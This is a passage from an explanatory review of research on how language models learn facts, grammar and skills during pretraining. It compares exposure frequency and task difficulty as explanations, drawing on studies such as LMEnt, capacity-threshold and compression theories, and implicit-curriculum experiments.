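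Names also cause errors. "Buffalo" can be a city, an animal or a football team, and a sentence may refer to "the team" without naming it. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, reduced these errors by annotating every article in English Wikipedia with the entities it mentions. They combined the links Wikipedia's editors had added, a program that uses context to identify which entity a name refers to, and another that connects phrases such as "the team" or "he" to a name. For 66 to 80 percent of test entities, this method found more correct passages than the text searches they compared it with. More than 97 percent of the passages it found were correct, even when they retrieved many per entity. For a text search that ignored capitalization and accepted aliases, that share fell to 27 percent.

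Gottesman and colleagues also used these annotations to test which count best tracks a model's accuracy. They compared accuracy with the number of passages that mention the subject of a question, the number that mention the answer, the number that mention both, and the page views of the Wikipedia articles. The number of passages that mention both tracked accuracy best, including in three models that other groups had trained on much broader text.

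### Recall and exposure

In an early study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues used document counts to estimate how often a fact appeared in the models' training data. They found that models struggle to learn facts that appear in few documents. Like most later studies, theirs tested only finished models, so it could show what a model had learned but not when.

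In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked how OLMo 7B, whose public training corpus is mostly English, learned facts across about 120 checkpoints. They asked each checkpoint about 1,197 facts in 12 languages, and counted the corpus documents containing both the subject and the answer as written in each language. By step 50,000, after about 209 billion tokens, the model answered roughly 80 percent of the English questions correctly, and it hardly improved over the next 1.5 trillion tokens.

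The link with frequency also appeared early. The correlation between a fact's log frequency and the probability of recalling it was weak at steps 5,000 and 10,000, but it was 0.95 at step 30,000 and 0.93 at step 400,000. These correlations are based on the share of facts the model recalls at each frequency level, so they leave out most of the variation between individual facts.

To test single facts, Liu, Wang and colleagues chose a frequency cutoff for each language and predicted that the model would recall every fact above it and none below it. The table shows five of the twelve languages.

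| Language | Best cutoff (documents) | Correct predictions | Recalled facts below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 83% | 209 |
| Russian | 370 | 72% | 330 |
| Catalan | 2,506 | 63% | 384 |
| Spanish | 12 | 60% | 169 |

The model recalls about 80 percent of the English facts, so the English figure is only slightly better than the accuracy of predicting that it recalls all of them. Most of the English failures don't seem to come from too few exposures, because recall barely changed between steps 50,000 and 400,000, even though the number of exposures to a typical fact grew about eightfold. Some of these failures may come from the wording of the questions.

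In the other languages, the model recalled many facts that it had rarely met in that language. Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute most of these exceptions to transfer from English. The model's internal representations of a rare fact and its English counterpart were more alike when it recalled the fact than when it didn't. If so, a count in Catalan or Arabic leaves out English text that helped the model learn the fact. But many of the exceptions involve relations with few possible answers, such as continent and religion, where a model can often guess correctly. The counts are also less reliable for languages that share an alphabet, since "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French.

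Christoph and colleagues estimated how much each exposure is worth. They trained eight models of four designs on the same Wikipedia text, about five billion tokens, and had them choose the answer to each question from a list. They then fitted the curve

P(correct) = 1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^α

where x is the number of sentences that contain both entities and α measures how efficiently a model learns from them. The table gives the values of this curve for the model with the lowest α and the one with the highest.

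| Exposures | GPT-2 design, 209 million parameters (α = 0.084) | Llama design, 360 million parameters (α = 0.120) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 10 | 28% | 34% |
| 100 | 40% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 62% |

On this curve, the first ten exposures raise accuracy more than the next ninety. The 12 percent accuracy at zero exposures reflects guessing, exposures the count missed, and facts the model can infer from other facts. The curve fits poorly for very frequent facts. The two models scored 83 and 85 percent on facts with at least 1,024 exposures.

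Christoph and colleagues also tested the models at 42 points in training, counting only the exposures up to each point. Among facts with the same low count, accuracy rose at first but soon levelled off. Models therefore seem to learn less from an exposure at the very start of training, perhaps because they can't yet interpret the sentence. After that, the number of times a model has seen a fact predicts recall about equally well for the rest of training.

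### Learning and forgetting in LMEnt

Models can also forget facts they have learned. Gottesman and colleagues tested their 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of widely varying popularity. For each interval between tests, they counted the passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer. A fact counted as learned if the model got it wrong at the start of the interval and right at the end, and as forgotten if the reverse was true.

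Both learning and forgetting increased with a fact's frequency, and so did the overall gain. The model forgot 5.2 percent of the facts with more than 1,000 exposures and learned 8 percent of those with 1 to 10. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that frequency alone does not determine what a model learns and forgets.

The conclusion is reasonable, but these two figures are weaker evidence for it than they seem. The 5.2 percent counts only losses, and the model also learned facts in the same group, so the figure doesn't show that knowledge of very frequent facts declined. In addition, a model can forget only facts it knows. Suppose it knows 60 of 100 frequent facts and 10 of 100 rare ones, and loses 8 percent of its known facts in each interval. It will forget about five frequent facts and one rare one, even though each known fact is equally likely to be forgotten. Dividing the number of forgotten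 facts by the number known at the start of the interval would remove this effect.

The 8 percent for rare facts is hard to interpret because the count covers a single interval, and a fact with five exposures in that interval may have had many more before it. Some of the newly correct answers may also be lucky guesses.

Other results from the same experiment support the conclusion better. Learning peaked between steps 80,000 and 100,000 for questions about countries, but between steps 60,000 and 80,000 for questions about religion. Across all questions, the model learned the largest share of facts in the last interval, when the learning rate was lowest. Gottesman and colleagues found this within every frequency group, so differences in frequency can't explain it.

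How the text refers to an entity may matter too. Among facts with more than 1,000 exposures, those the model answered correctly had a higher share of training steps in which the text named both entities, instead of using "he" or "the 47th president". The difference was small for facts with 10 to 1,000 exposures and absent for the rarest. This is only a correlation, and Gottesman and colleagues suggest testing whether naming matters by replacing pronouns and descriptions with names.

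A false statement in the prompt is also less likely to change a model's answer when the true fact was frequent in training. Gottesman and colleagues put a statement such as "The capital of France is Rome" in the prompt and then asked for the capital. The model was more likely to repeat the false answer if the subject and the true answer had rarely occurred together in training.

### A threshold that falls with model size

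In LMEnt, increasing model size from 170 million to 1 billion parameters improved recall of facts with at least 100 exposures but had little effect on rarer ones. Christoph and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They compared models of about 200 million and 400 million parameters, and the larger model of each design did better on facts with fewer than 1,024 exposures. On more frequent facts, two of the four designs improved with size and two got slightly worse.

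The results are easier to reconcile if each model learns few facts below some threshold frequency, and if this threshold is lower for larger models. Small and large models would then both know the facts well above their thresholds and miss those well below, so size would matter mainly for facts of intermediate frequency. Differences between the tests may explain part of the remaining disagreement, which concerns facts with fewer than 100 exposures. The LMEnt models had to produce the answer, while Christoph and colleagues' models had to choose it from a list, which requires less knowledge.

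Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, derive such a threshold from limited capacity. They treat a fully trained model as an ideal learner that minimizes its average loss while storing at most M bits. Storing one bit of information about a fact reduces surprisal by one bit each time the fact comes up, so if the fact has frequency f, the average loss falls by f.

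The same bit of capacity could instead help to predict ordinary web text. Suppose that the loss on web text falls with capacity as

loss(M) = C + A × M^−α

where C, A and α are constants. One more bit then lowers this loss by αA × M^−(α+1). If facts make up only a small part of the text, a fact is worth storing only if f exceeds that amount, so

threshold frequency ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

A larger model has already learned the most valuable patterns in web text. Spending more capacity on that text helps it less, so it can use the capacity for rarer facts.

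To test the formula, Gu and colleagues invented 10,000 biographies and divided them into 100 groups whose frequencies followed a power law. The training text was 1 percent biographies and 99 percent educational web pages. They defined the threshold as the frequency of the first group, going from most to least frequent, with accuracy below 80 percent. This threshold fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 1.152. The loss on the web text gave α = 0.283, so the formula predicted an exponent of 1.283, fairly close to the measured value.

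Suppose a model with 100 million parameters has a threshold of 1,000 occurrences in a certain corpus. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large has a threshold about 14 times lower (10^1.152), or roughly 70 occurrences. The predicted exponent would give about 52. A fact that occurs 300 times is then below the smaller model's threshold but well above the larger one's. The smallest model that can learn it has about 280 million parameters.

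The quantization model implies the same relation between exponents. If excess loss falls as N^−α with the number of parameters N, the rarest skill that fits in a network has a frequency proportional to N^−(α+1). Both theories assume that a network stores whatever is most useful, and the biography experiment is evidence that trained networks nearly do, at least when the facts are about equally difficult.

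Evidence from ordinary models is less direct. Gu and colleagues tested the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families on PopQA, using page views in place of frequency. Within each family, the minimum popularity at which models reliably recalled a fact fell roughly as a power law of model size, but the exponent varied between families. The LMEnt comparison showed that page views are a weaker substitute for exposure than a count of both entities.

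### Why more exposures may not help

Under the capacity argument, whether a model learns a fact depends on the fact's share of the training text. Training for longer increases the number of exposures but not the share, so it should not help a model learn a fact whose share is below the threshold. Gu and colleagues tested this with 320,000 equally frequent biographies that together made up 20 percent of the text. After 512 billion tokens, a 70-million-parameter model had seen each biography about 3,000 times but recalled almost nothing from them.

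When the biographies made up more than 40 percent of the text, the number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy was inversely proportional to their share, so the model needed a fixed number of exposures, as the quantization model assumes. At lower shares, the number of steps grew much faster. At 25 percent, it was more than 2.9 times the prediction of a power law fitted to the higher shares. So exposure count is a good guide to learning time only for facts well above the threshold.

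If the share is what matters, discarding some facts should help a model learn the others. Gu and colleagues confirmed this with a 410-million-parameter model and 1.28 million biographies. With the full set, accuracy stayed near zero even when biographies made up 30 percent of the text. When they kept a random quarter of the biographies, so that each remaining biography appeared more often, accuracy reached 23.5 percent. Keeping 56.25 percent raised it to 39.8 percent, but at 62.5 percent it fell to near zero.

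The changes are abrupt because the biographies are alike in format and frequency, so they cross the threshold together. Gu and colleagues expect the jumps to be less visible in natural collections such as Wikipedia, where facts differ in difficulty and may have different thresholds.

### Learning facts as compression

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) arrive at a similar threshold in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* by treating a language model as a way to compress text. The compressed version consists of the model and the extra information needed to reconstruct the text from it. Storing a regularity takes up space in the model but reduces the extra information needed. A model of limited size should therefore first store regularities that save space in nearly every sentence, such as grammar, then common facts, then rarer ones.

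Their theory describes text as sentences that each express a fact in some grammatical form. New facts keep appearing, but facts that have already come up often are more likely to come up again. After n − 1 sentences, the next sentence repeats a fact that has occurred N_k times with probability

(N_k − d)/(n − 1 + c)

and otherwise introduces a new one. Here d is a number between 0 and 1, and c is another constant. In the long run, the frequency of the k-th most common fact is proportional to k^(−1/d).

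Pan and colleagues prove an upper bound on the excess loss of the best possible predictor after N sentences. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the part of the bound due to grammar shrinks as 1/N and the part due to facts as 1/N^(1−d). With d = 0.7, ten times as much text cuts the grammar part to 10 percent of its earlier value, but the fact part only to about 50 percent. The fact part shrinks more slowly because the supply of new facts is unlimited, while the amount of grammar is fixed.

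For model size, they assume that the error on a fact falls exponentially with the memory m_k that the model devotes to it. In the simplest case, where each bit halves the error, the model has to minimise

Σ p_k × 2^(−m_k)

where p_k is the frequency of fact k and the m_k add up to the model's capacity. At the optimum, p_k × 2^(−m_k) is the same for every fact that receives any memory, since otherwise moving memory from one fact to another would lower the total. A fact that is eight times as frequent as another therefore receives three more bits, and facts below a certain frequency receive none. Unlike in the quantization model, a fact need not be either fully stored or absent.

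As capacity C grows, this cutoff frequency falls as C^(−1/d) and the excess loss falls as C^(−(1/d − 1)). With d = 0.7, the exponents are about 1.43 and 0.43. They differ by exactly one, as in the argument about competition with web text.

To test the theory, Pan and colleagues trained models on synthetic biographies with unequal frequencies and tracked the loss separately for four frequency classes. At first the loss fell in every class, which they attribute to the models learning grammar. After that, it fell soonest for the most frequent class and later for the rarer ones. As model size increased, the loss fell first for the most frequent class, and the rarest class improved only in the larger models.

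They also trained models on biographies that were all equally frequent. As model size increased, the loss hardly changed until a critical size, then fell sharply and levelled off again. Since the biographies had the same format in both cases, the unequal frequencies must have caused the gradual progression from common to rare people. But frequency was not the only source of order, because even with equal frequencies, models of intermediate size had learned some attributes of most people and not others.

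The cutoff also appeared for individual facts. A model with 7.2 million parameters consistently gave wrong answers about facts that occurred fewer than 508 times in the training set. More passes through the set didn't help, which agrees with the finding about facts below the threshold. The number 508 applies only to that model and dataset, because the model would divide its capacity differently among a different mixture of facts.

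Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern in models trained on real web text. Small models failed on PopQA questions about unpopular entities, and larger ones did better. This comparison also used popularity instead of exposure counts. They also compared how loss fell on web text and on the synthetic datasets, and inferred that fact frequencies in the web text follow a power law with an exponent between 1.35 and 1.5. The estimate assumes that facts account for the shape of the loss curve.

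### New facts about familiar entities

All of these counts refer to exposures to the fact itself. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) tested whether a model learns new facts more easily about entities it has often seen before. They selected 100 people and places, some frequent and some rare in OLMo's training corpus. They then trained OLMo 7B and two Llama models further on recent versions of about 9,000 Wikipedia articles about or mentioning them. After each pass through the articles, they asked ten questions about each entity and counted the entity as learned if the model's average score was at least 60 percent.

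The models repeatedly learned and forgot the frequent entities, even as their loss on the articles kept falling. Few of the rare entities reached 60 percent, and some never did in any model. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that earlier frequency is the strongest predictor of whether a model learns updated facts about an entity.

Their average scores suggest a more limited conclusion. The table compares each model before the extra training with its best checkpoint.

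| Model | Frequent entities | Rare entities |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 49% to 56% | 33% to 42% |
| Llama 8B | 60% to 63% | 44% to 47% |
| Llama 1B | 38% to 50% | 22% to 33% |

Both groups gained about the same amount. Rare entities started around 16 percentage points lower, so fewer of them passed 60 percent. Earlier frequency clearly predicts how much a model knows about an entity, but in these averages it made little difference to how much the model gained from the new articles.

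## The order in which grammar and tasks are learned

Uses of a grammatical rule or a skill are much harder to count than words or facts, so most studies of grammar and tasks don't count them. Instead, they compare the order in which different models learn the same abilities. These orders are often similar. Frequency could explain this if the same abilities come up often in every training corpus, but so could difficulty, if the same abilities are hard for every model.

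### Early studies of grammar

In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020), Yian Zhang and colleagues compared models trained on 1 million to 1 billion words of text. The models needed 10 million to 100 million words to learn most of the grammatical and semantic features tested, but far more to learn commonsense knowledge and the other skills required for standard language-understanding tests. Frequency could explain this difference, since every sentence involves grammar while any single piece of common sense seldom comes up. But the language-understanding tests may also be harder, because they often require a model to combine several pieces of knowledge.

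In *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (2020), Charles Yu and colleagues tested models on subject-verb agreement and on reflexive pronouns such as "herself". The models did consistently better with some nouns than with others, but their accuracy was unrelated to how common the noun was, even though the frequencies spanned four orders of magnitude. The LongTail-Swap tests likewise found no significant link between noun frequency and accuracy on agreement in models trained on 100 million words. The frequency of the grammatical construction itself could still matter, because models may learn it from sentences with other nouns.

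Leshem Choshen and colleagues (2022) found that models with different random starting points, architectures and training corpora learned the grammatical phenomena in the BLiMP test in a similar order, even when their final scores differed. A model's overall score was nearly enough to predict which phenomena it had learned. Choshen and colleagues suggested that the models share an inductive bias, meaning a tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others. But all the models learned from English, and a construction that is rare in one large English corpus is probably rare in most of them, so frequency could also explain the similar order.

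### One order across ten open models

Liu and colleagues extended the comparison from grammar to tasks. Their implicit curriculum hypothesis is that models learn simple skills before the complex ones built from them, in an order that is similar across models and training corpora.

They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural, naming a country's capital, translating a word, adding two numbers and answering a question about a short passage. Some came from a 1976 kit of psychological tests. Another 38 are composite tasks that chain simple operations, such as translating "hello" into French and putting the result in capitals. An answer counts only if it matches the correct one exactly.

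The ten models came from four families (Pythia, OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360) and ranged from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints of each, all from the first trillion tokens of training. The checkpoints were roughly 50 billion tokens apart for a model followed over the full trillion, and 15 billion apart for Pythia, which trained on 300 billion.

All the models learned copying first. Simple string operations, finding facts in a passage and working out whom a pronoun refers to came next, followed by simple logic and world knowledge. Multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came last. With an absolute threshold of 80 percent accuracy, the rank correlation between two models' learning orders averaged 0.81 across the 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93.

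### Why agreement depends on the threshold

The table shows how far the rank correlations fall under relative thresholds, for the 36 pairs among nine of the models.

| Criterion for having learned a task | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 50% of the model's best accuracy | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
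| 80% of the model's best accuracy | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that weak models may explain the difference. For example, a model that guesses on a test with five options will score about 20 percent. If its best score is 24 percent, it reaches 80 percent of its best while it is still guessing. The time at which it reaches that threshold is therefore mostly noise, which lowers the correlation.

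Absolute thresholds have the opposite problem. All the tasks that a model never learns tie for last place in its order, so two models' orders can correlate strongly just because the models fail at the same tasks. Suppose that two models fail to learn the same 40 of 100 tasks and learn the other 60 in unrelated orders. The rank correlation is still 0.77. With 20 unlearned tasks instead of 40, it is 0.48. Under a relative threshold, almost no tasks count as unlearned, because a model has to reach only a fraction of its own best score.

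Some tasks certainly belong in that group. Fourteen of the 38 composite tasks involve spelling a word backwards, and the models' accuracy on such tasks usually stayed at zero throughout training. The mean of 0.81 therefore partly reflects agreement about which tasks the models don't learn, and the mean of 0.50 probably understates agreement about the rest. Restricting the correlation to tasks that both models learn would avoid the first problem and reduce the second.

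Small tests also add noise. The test of ignoring irrelevant context has five questions, basic arithmetic has ten, and the tests of simple logical operations have 12 each. On a test with 12 questions, one lucky answer raises accuracy by about 8 percentage points, which can make a task appear to be learned at an earlier checkpoint.

### Composite tasks and their components

In 54 of 76 cases, models learned a composite task no earlier than either of its two components. In 19 cases the composite came before one component, and in 3 it came before both. It is unclear how 38 composite tasks and ten models give 76 cases. If the order were random, without ties, the composite would come last in a third of cases and first in another third. The actual shares were 71 and 4 percent, so the order is far from random.

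Part of this pattern would arise even if models had nothing extra to learn to combine two skills. Suppose a model forms plurals correctly 85 percent of the time and capitalises words correctly 85 percent of the time. If its errors on the two steps are independent, it will get both right only 72 percent of the time, so the composite will miss the 80 percent threshold that both simple tasks have passed. The composite will pass only when accuracy on each step reaches about 89 percent. A composite that a model never learns also counts as coming no earlier than its components, whatever the reason for the failure.

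The exceptions may also reflect the design of the tests more than how models learn. All three cases in which models learned a composite before both of its components involve finding a first letter. In the paper's examples, the simple version of this task gives the model a whole sentence, "the cat went up the tree", but the composite versions give it a single word. Models may have learned the composites first because finding the first letter was easier in them. Some composites also have shortcuts. For example, the last letter of "Afghanistan" spelled backwards is just its first letter, "A", so a model can find it without reversing the word.

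These results fit the idea that a model must learn components before it can learn their combinations, but frequency predicts the same order, because components occur at least as often as their combinations.

### Predicting learning curves from internal activity

Liu and colleagues could also predict how accuracy on a composite task would change during training without testing the model on that task at each checkpoint. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activity just before it answered, using only prompts that it answered correctly. This average, called a function vector, represents what the model does to perform the task. They then predicted the composite task's accuracy curve from the curves of other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors.

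The average R² ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models. Using only simple tasks to make the predictions raised the average error in accuracy by 13.5 percentage points, but R² fell only moderately and even rose in two models. R² here is a squared correlation, so it measures whether the predicted curve rises at the right time and ignores whether it is too high or too low. Simple tasks therefore predict when a model improves on a composite task much better than they predict how accurate it is.

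Tasks the model handles in similar ways also have similar learning curves. These tasks may be similar in difficulty, but they may also be similar in frequency, because text that contains one translation often contains others. The method can't forecast how the model will learn a task it can't yet do, because the vector comes from prompts the model already answers correctly.

### Difficulty or a shared frequency ranking

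Liu and colleagues do not count how often each task appears in a corpus. The stable order they found could reflect difficulty, since copying a string is presumably easier than multistep arithmetic regardless of the training data. It could also reflect frequency if the tasks have roughly the same frequency ranking in all the corpora, which could easily be true of large corpora of web text.

Models from the same family learn in barely more similar orders than models from different families. Averaging the published correlations gives 0.82 for pairs in the same family and 0.81 for pairs in different families. The smallest Pythia model's order correlates more strongly with that of the smallest OLMo-2 model (0.84) than with that of the largest Pythia model (0.79), although all the Pythia models were trained on the same text. Either frequency is not decisive, or the frequency rankings in these corpora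 are nearly the same. Model size seems to matter more. The average correlation is 0.88 among the six models with at least 7 billion parameters, but 0.77 between these and the four smaller ones.

Comparing the two LLM360 models, Amber and Crystal, is one way to find out. Both have 7 billion parameters, but Amber's training text is mainly natural language, while Crystal's is oriented towards code. The correlation between the orders in which they learn is 0.87 with the 80 percent absolute threshold. With the relative thresholds, it is 0.49 at half the best accuracy and 0.63 at 80 percent of it.

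The corpora are very different overall, but whether the value of 0.87 is evidence for difficulty depends on how much they differ in the frequencies of these particular tasks. Suppose that frequency is the only common influence on the two orders, and that everything else that affects them is random. Then the correlation between the orders can't be higher, on average, than the correlation between the two frequency rankings. Frequency alone could produce 0.87 if the frequency rankings had a correlation of 0.95, but not if they had a correlation of 0.5.

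The most informative tasks are those whose frequency ranking reverses between the corpora. Suppose that putting a word in capitals comes up 40 times per million tokens in Crystal's corpus and 5 times in Amber's, while translating a word into French comes up once in Crystal's and 10 times in Amber's. If frequency determines the order, Crystal should learn to capitalise first and Amber should learn to translate first. If difficulty determines it, both should learn the easier task first. Liu and colleagues report that models generally learn capitalisation before translation. That would be good evidence for difficulty if a count showed that translation is more common than capitalisation in Amber's corpus.

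For some of their tasks, one could get a rough count by searching for passages that contain both "hello" and "bonjour", "child" and "children", or "Afghanistan" and "Kabul". Logic and reading comprehension have no such pairs to search for. The counts would have the same faults as exposure counts for facts. If a developer trains a model on text and code in separate stages, the count should cover only what the model has seen so far.

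### Estimating skill frequencies from gradients

The researchers who proposed the quantization model tried to count skills without naming them in advance. Their idea was that if a model makes two predictions with the same internal machinery, the two predictions should call for similar changes to its parameters. The method has five steps:

1. Run the smallest Pythia model on text held out from training, and select 10,000 tokens to which it gives a probability of more than about 90 percent. Leave out tokens that it could predict by copying a phrase from earlier in the passage.
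2. For each token, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, and scale all gradients to the same length.
3. Measure the angle between every pair of gradients.
4. Group tokens whose gradients point in similar directions into a chosen number of clusters, such as 400.
5. Count the tokens in each cluster, and use this number as an estimate of how often text requires the skill.

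Many of the clusters made sense. In one, the model predicted many different numbers to continue a numbered sequence. Most clusters contained predictions of a single token, but these were usually grouped for a recognisable reason beyond the shared token.

The researchers ranked the clusters by size and plotted size against rank. The curve depended on the number of clusters, so they plotted curves for many cluster counts and measured the slope of the curves' outer edge. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the slope was −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.083.

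They also tried the method on their parity subtasks, whose frequencies they had set. The slope should have been −1.4, but the clusters gave about −1.1. That error of 0.3 is nearly twice the gap between measurement and prediction in the language model, so the agreement there only weakly supports the theory. The researchers describe the measurement as quite imprecise and acknowledge that assigning each token to a single skill is probably unrealistic.

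The method has further limits for studying the order of learning. It includes only tokens that the smallest model already predicts confidently, so a skill that this model never learned can't have a cluster. A skill needed for one token in 10,000 would contribute about one token to the sample. The researchers also compared the cluster sizes with a scaling exponent but not with the times at which the model learned each skill, so they didn't test whether it learned the skills with larger clusters earlier.

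### Frequency and difficulty in a model that names numbers

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, estimate both the frequency of skills and the time at which a model learns them. As in the solvable model of skill learning, progress on a skill under plain gradient descent is proportional to the share p of examples that require it. If the network needs to make an amount of progress d, each of those examples contributes s, and the learning rate is η, then the time to learn the skill is

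time ≈ d / (ηps)

The ratio d/s, called conditional complexity, measures how hard the skill is to learn for a network that already has a given set of other skills. Unlike difficulty in the solvable model, it can change during training. For example, a skill with a complexity of 50 that 5 percent of examples require would take 1,000 units of time to learn. If the network first learns another skill that reduces the complexity to 10, the original skill takes 200 units from then on.

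They tested the theory on a transformer with about 29,000 parameters, trained on only 300 numbers to convert numerals into English, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". For each word the model had to produce, they estimated how much the training between each pair of consecutive checkpoints helped. They then looked for groups of words that benefited at the same times. Each group is a candidate skill, such as handling what follows "hundred". The skill's frequency is the share of all words that fall in its group, and its acquisition time is the period when those words improved. They roughly measured its complexity by the number of parameter groups involved in the change.

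The number of candidate skills depends on the cutoff for how much each additional group must explain. The table gives the rank correlations with acquisition time at three values of this cutoff.

| Cutoff | Complexity | Frequency divided by complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.68 | −0.77 |
| 3% | 0.81 | −0.78 |
| 5% | 0.87 | −0.74 |

All the correlations have the predicted sign, with complex skills learned later and skills with a high ratio of frequency to complexity learned earlier. But taking frequency into account strengthens the correlation only at the 1 percent cutoff. At the other two cutoffs, complexity alone gives a stronger correlation, slightly at one and clearly at the other. Minniti and colleagues also report that later skills tended to be less frequent, but it remains uncertain from the correlations how much frequency contributes once complexity is known.

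The estimates are also not independent of each other, because the groups, their frequencies and their timing all come from the same record of one training run. On held-out words, the groups accounted for only 45 to 53 percent of the variation in how much each update helped. Minniti and colleagues call the correlations a consistency check, not an independent measurement of complexity. They have not yet tried the method on natural language or large language models.

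### A frequency test with the rule set in advance

When researchers can choose among many ways to count frequency and many criteria for learning, some combination may by chance support the claim that frequency predicts learning order. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) guarded against this by fixing their measure of frequency and their rule for interpreting the result before they counted anything.

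They study concepts that people use to judge texts, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise or whether a story's world is coherent. In their main experiment, one model labels texts by one of these concepts. Another model sees some of the labelled texts and writes an instruction that should reproduce the labels. The first model then applies this instruction to other texts, and how closely the new labels match its original ones shows how well the instruction conveyed the concept.

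One study compared 14 open models of 1.2 billion to 73 billion parameters and placed them on a scale of general capability, based on 240 simple judgments that a program can check. For each of 1,270 concepts, it fitted a curve to the models' performance along this scale and took the curve's midpoint as the point of acquisition. This tests whether more capable models master rarer concepts, not whether a single model learns frequent concepts earlier in training.

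To measure frequency, they counted how often each word and each pair of adjacent words in a concept's name appeared in Dolma, a large open corpus, then averaged the logarithms of the counts. They used Dolma because they couldn't search the models' actual training corpora.

Spangher and colleagues tested whether frequency predicts the capability a model needs, using 37 concepts that a sufficiently capable model could use from the name alone. Frequency would count as a predictor if its correlation with the capability required was −0.35 or lower in both the Llama and the Qwen family, with confidence intervals entirely below zero. None of the 12 combinations of model family, frequency measure and treatment of incomplete data met this criterion, and most of the correlations were slightly positive. Across all 1,270 concepts, the correlation between frequency and acquisition was 0.03 (confidence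 interval −0.02 to 0.09). It was clearly negative only for concepts used to judge press releases, at −0.18.

The form of the concept didn't help to explain the order either. After adjusting for frequency, compact, checkable concepts, such as splitting a long proof into lemmas, came no earlier than vaguer ones. The result is evidence against this measure of frequency, but not evidence that difficulty determines the order.

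Some of the acquisition points are also uncertain. The strongest of the 14 models scores 2.55 on the capability scale, but the fitted midpoint for "provide context and continuity" is 3.79. Performance on 884 of the 1,270 concepts was still rising at the top of the scale, so many of the midpoints may be extrapolations. Errors in the midpoints would weaken any correlation with frequency.

The larger problem is that the counts measure how often the words in a concept's name appear, whether or not they refer to the concept. "Active voice" has one of the most common names, yet models acquire it late. Its frequency score is 7.25, which corresponds to about 18 million occurrences. If "active" and "voice" each occurred 100 million times and "active voice" occurred 560,000 times, the average of the three logarithms would be 7.25, even though most of the occurrences would be in unrelated phrases like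 "active volcano" or "voice message". If the full phrase were ten times rarer, the score would fall only to 6.92.

Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't separate the use of common English words from exposure to the concept. As with facts, counting passages that mention related terms together might work better. For "active voice", these could be passages that also mention verbs, sentences or writing style. Spangher and colleagues leave such counts to future work.

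## Synthetic experiments that set frequency and difficulty separately

The parity subtasks in the quantization experiments differed only in frequency. With synthetic data, an experimenter can also make all skills equally frequent and vary their difficulty, for example by changing the number of steps in a calculation, or make one skill build on another. The most informative design makes hard skills frequent and easy skills rare, because frequency and difficulty then predict opposite learning orders.

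Frequency predicts learning order imperfectly even when tasks are equally difficult. Minniti and colleagues trained a small network on 64 tasks, each of which asks whether the sum of two particular bits is odd or even. The most common task was 64 times as frequent as the rarest. The rank correlation between frequency and acquisition time was −0.80, and in four further runs it ranged from −0.63 to −0.77. They attribute the remaining variation to quirks in how the network learns each task and to bits that several tasks share. So a correlation of only 0.8 in a language model would not be enough to show that some skills are inherently harder than others.

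### Modular arithmetic with equally frequent lengths

Wang and colleagues varied difficulty using arithmetic on the numbers from 0 to 22, where results wrap around like hours on a clock, so 15 + 12 gives 4 and 5 × 7 gives 12. Each example is an expression of additions, subtractions and multiplications, followed by its answer. The training loss covered only the answer, so the model couldn't lower it by learning to predict the expression. A model that has learned nothing guesses among 23 answers, which gives a surprisal of about 4.5 bits.

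The expressions had lengths L from 1 to 10. Wang and colleagues trained the same eight-layer transformer on two datasets of 51.2 million examples each. In the first, all lengths were equally common. In the second, the frequency of each length was proportional to L^−2, so length 1 made up about 65 percent of the examples and length 10 made up 0.6 percent.

In both runs, the model learned short expressions first and long ones last. In the first run, it mastered lengths 1 to 3 early, while the longest expressions remained much harder throughout. That run should have shown no such order if all that mattered was how often each length appeared.

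Wang and colleagues also compared the order in which individual examples were learned. Of 10,000 held-out expressions, 5,955 had a measurable learning time in both runs. In each run, they counted how many of these expressions the model had learned before each one. The correlation between the two runs' counts was 0.87, and the counts differed more for expressions learned late.

Length alone could produce a correlation of 0.87. The held-out set contains about 1,000 expressions of each length, so the 5,955 expressions come from at least six lengths. If both runs learned six lengths strictly one after another, but in unrelated orders within each length, the correlation would be 0.97. The observed correlation therefore shows that the broad order from easy to hard holds when frequencies change greatly, but not that expressions of the same length are learned in a consistent order.

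### More exposure at different stages of training

Wang and colleagues showed that frequency still affected when the model learned an expression. They sorted a pool of training examples by when a reference run had learned them. One group contained the examples learned in the first 5,000 steps, another those not learned within 400,000 steps, and 100 bins covered equal stretches of training in between. They resumed training from steps 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000, for 10,000 steps each. In each continuation, they moved 10 percentage points of the sampling probability from the earliest-learned group to a single bin. The average bin held at most 1 percent of the data, so the extra 10 points made its examples at least 11 times as frequent.

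The model's loss on held-out expressions fell fastest when the extra examples came from bins that the reference run had learned around or soon after the step where training resumed.

| Training resumed at step | Most useful bins | Speed-up in reaching a target loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 25–30 | 2.3 times |
| 200,000 | 50–60 | 3.4 times |
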